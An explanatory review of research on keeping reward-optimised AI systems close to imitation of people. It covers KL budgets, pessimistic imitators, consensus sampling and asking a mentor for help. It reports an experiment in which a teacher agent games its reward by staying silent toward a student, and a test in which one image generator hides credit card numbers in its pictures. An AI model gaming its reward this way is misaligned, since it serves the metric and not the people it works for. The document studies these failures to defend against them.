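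A step count is an artificial trigger, and the theorem covers it only because Solomonoff induction gives every program some weight. A real model may give almost no weight to the idea that people would change their behaviour at step 2⁴⁰. The point is more practical when applied to ordinary surprises. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

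### The teacher and the student

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens with a real language model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The pretrained version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model then close to the state of the art, was the reference model and also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier rated how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

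The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. When the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the researchers raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and slowly raised the budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty exchanges use few tokens. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, a conversation has room for six ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The teacher also learned to use single instead of double line spacing, which left room for more empty exchanges.

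An empty line after "Teacher:" is improbable at first, so the agent had to spend much of its budget on the first few. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral predicted more of them, and continuing used almost none of the budget. The same updating on context made harmful behaviour easier to bring out after a few sentences, except that here the trained model wrote the context itself. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it spent nearly all of it on the same pattern and partly succeeded.

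GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the model that had moved less from the reference model.

| Comparison | Less optimised model judged better | Less optimised model judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

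The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. They include uncertainty from the choice of transcripts but not from the small number of training runs. There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. No person judged the transcripts, though recognizing that a silent teacher is a bad one takes little expertise.

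### Was the silence in the data?

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations, which is about how rare a behavior an agent can always choose within a 10-nat limit. They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. This would be an example, in a real model, of KL divergence not obeying the triangle inequality.

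However, nobody measured how common such transcripts are. Text from the web includes blank forms, broken subtitles and scripts with missing lines, so a name followed by nothing may be less rare than it seems. If so, Mixtral was imitating its data accurately, and the agent found an unusual pattern in that data rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The student would be no better off, but the result would be weaker evidence for the theorem.

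The agent may also have settled on a simple pattern because its policy, a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, could not learn a complicated one. Cohen and colleagues think that silence is probably optimal for this reward, but a student who answered "Great!" every time could produce nearly twice as much reward per reply while using only a token or two more. The exact optimum at 20 nats might therefore be a different repetitive conversation. It must get at least as much reward as the silent teacher, so the experiment at least shows that the budget allows a policy that scores well and teaches badly.

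Giving empty replies a score of 0 would remove this particular exploit, but the KL budget was supposed to protect against such mistakes in the reward and failed to. Cohen and colleagues say their results help explain why the quality curves of Gao and colleagues turn down at moderate divergences.

The researchers say the experiment gives the theorem only limited support. The results are consistent with the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with little penalty. The experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with this reward. It also didn't involve the kind of unprecedented event the theorem describes.

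### Longer conversations

Researchers often report KL divergence per token. A budget of 20 nats comes to 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.04 over 512, so by this measure the longer conversation should look more like the reference model's.

Cohen and colleagues trained their agents further on 512-token conversations. With 10 nats of divergence, the share of empty replies stayed about the same, and with 20 nats it rose. Almost all the divergence comes from entering the silent pattern, and staying in it adds little. If entering it adds C nats, the average over n tokens is about C/n, which shrinks as the conversation gets longer even though the behaviour stays just as strange. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

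A related weakness is that when rewards accumulate, a fixed β that keeps a model well behaved in short conversations can fail in long ones, even if the reward and the reference model stay the same. Suppose entering a bad pattern carries a penalty of 20 nats under the reference model, and the pattern then receives 0.1 more reward per exchange than ordinary conversation. At β = 1, the posterior odds of the pattern after n exchanges are about e^(0.1n − 20). The odds are even at 200 exchanges and 22,000 to 1 in the pattern's favor at 300.

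### Changing the distance or changing the imitator

Cohen and colleagues also consider a cap on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. A 10% cap would let a model commit an act 10% of the time even if the reference model never did, whereas a cap on KL divergence would rule that act out. They prove that under a total variation cap, only actions that are optimal for the reward can gain probability, so the cap fails even if the reference model imitates people perfectly.

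A limit on chi-squared divergence would be stricter than one on KL divergence. If the reference model gives reward-seeking a probability of one in a billion, a chi-squared limit of 100 allows it about 0.03% of the time, whereas a KL limit of 21 nats allows it every time. But the imitator would still be uncertain about the people it imitates.

Cohen and colleagues keep the KL divergence but propose replacing the imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, it maintains many models of the people it imitates and weights them by how well they fit. It then keeps only the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that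 any remaining model assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

For example, suppose three models of an honest official remain plausible.

| | Approve | Refer to a colleague | Take a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with weight 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model with weight 30% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model with weight 10% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
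| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The pessimistic imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An optimiser that starts from the ordinary imitator can take bribes every time with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from it, but one that starts from the pessimistic imitator can't take any bribes if its KL divergence is to stay finite.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true model of the people is among those that remain, the lowest probability for any action can't exceed the probability that the people themselves give it. Replacing their probability with a smaller one in the KL formula can only increase the result, so

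KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖people).

Any policy whose divergence from the pessimistic imitator stays within a given limit therefore stays within the same limit of divergence from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This protects the developer only as much as a KL budget measured from the people would. If the people take a bribe once in a million decisions, a budget of 13.8 nats still allows taking one every time. The people's biases also still carry over into the posterior.

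### The price of asking

The true model has to be in the collection from the start, and no program is an exact model of a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* calls the assumption that the collection contains the true model infeasible in many settings. The developer also has to choose α. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by its starting weight, so if it starts with a weight of one in a million, α must be one in 100 million to give 99% confidence that it stays in. Nobody knows the true model's starting weight, and setting α very low to be safe keeps more odd models in the collection, which leads to more questions.

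The questions do become rarer. The paper proves that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking is finite. In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agent, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. If every model starts with the same weight, its bound on this sum is about 10⁵⁰ for the example, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step.

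The paper also proves that events that would be extremely unlikely with the people in charge remain unlikely when the imitator acts. This bound is also loose, because it shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the original probability.

The main obstacle to using the pessimistic imitator with large language models is that nobody knows how to compute it or a good approximation, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it in the teacher experiment. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Models trained on the same text in the same way might all assign similar probabilities to silence, so taking the lowest would change little.

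### Agreement between models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that developers can run today if they have several models and can read the probabilities those models give. The developer assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output y, and accepts it with probability

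(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If the algorithm rejects y, it tries again, up to R times, and then declines to answer. It almost never accepts an output that has high probability under only one model. The probability of unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe".

In one test, two of three image generators were ordinary and the third hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It declined to answer 37% of the time when allowed one try and never when allowed four. The test was easy because the third generator gave all its probability to a single picture, to which the others gave very low probability.

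The guarantee also limits how far an optimised policy that stays close to the algorithm can move from the safe models. Since the algorithm gives no output more than R times its average probability under those models, a policy within b nats of the algorithm is within b + log R nats of that average. With four tries, log R is only 1.4 nats. But the models can share a mistake about people. If every safe model gives too much probability to silent teachers, the algorithm won't correct this, because it favours outputs the models agree on. The pessimistic imitator avoids this only by assuming that one of its models is exactly right.

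Consensus can also fail by declining to answer too often. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because two of them can assign vastly different probabilities to the same long text. They expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers.

### Means that nobody would have used

Staying close to people also limits what a system can achieve. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach may hold back superhuman intelligence, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". A commenter on a forum post about the paper objected that people can often recognise a good result but not the steps towards it. The commenter would reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if a person would never think of some of its steps. Another commenter thought that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new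 situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too.

A commenter also suggested checking whether outputs look normal at several scales. A transcript of silence may look only slightly odd token by token, but its summary, "the teacher ignored the student throughout", is plainly abnormal. The commenter noted that a KL penalty measured from the real people would already account for this, but a developer can't compute that penalty.

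*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that pursues reward and can ask a mentor what to do whenever a situation is unlike those it has met before. The paper notes that most earlier work on asking for help covered only safety. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its questions become rarer, even when some mistakes are permanent and no situation repeats exactly.

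The agent must be able to tell which situations are similar, and similar situations must call for similar actions. Learning can also be very slow. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall requires about four million times as many steps. The benchmark is the mentor's performance, so the guarantee doesn't cover finding a cure for malaria unless the mentor could have found one.
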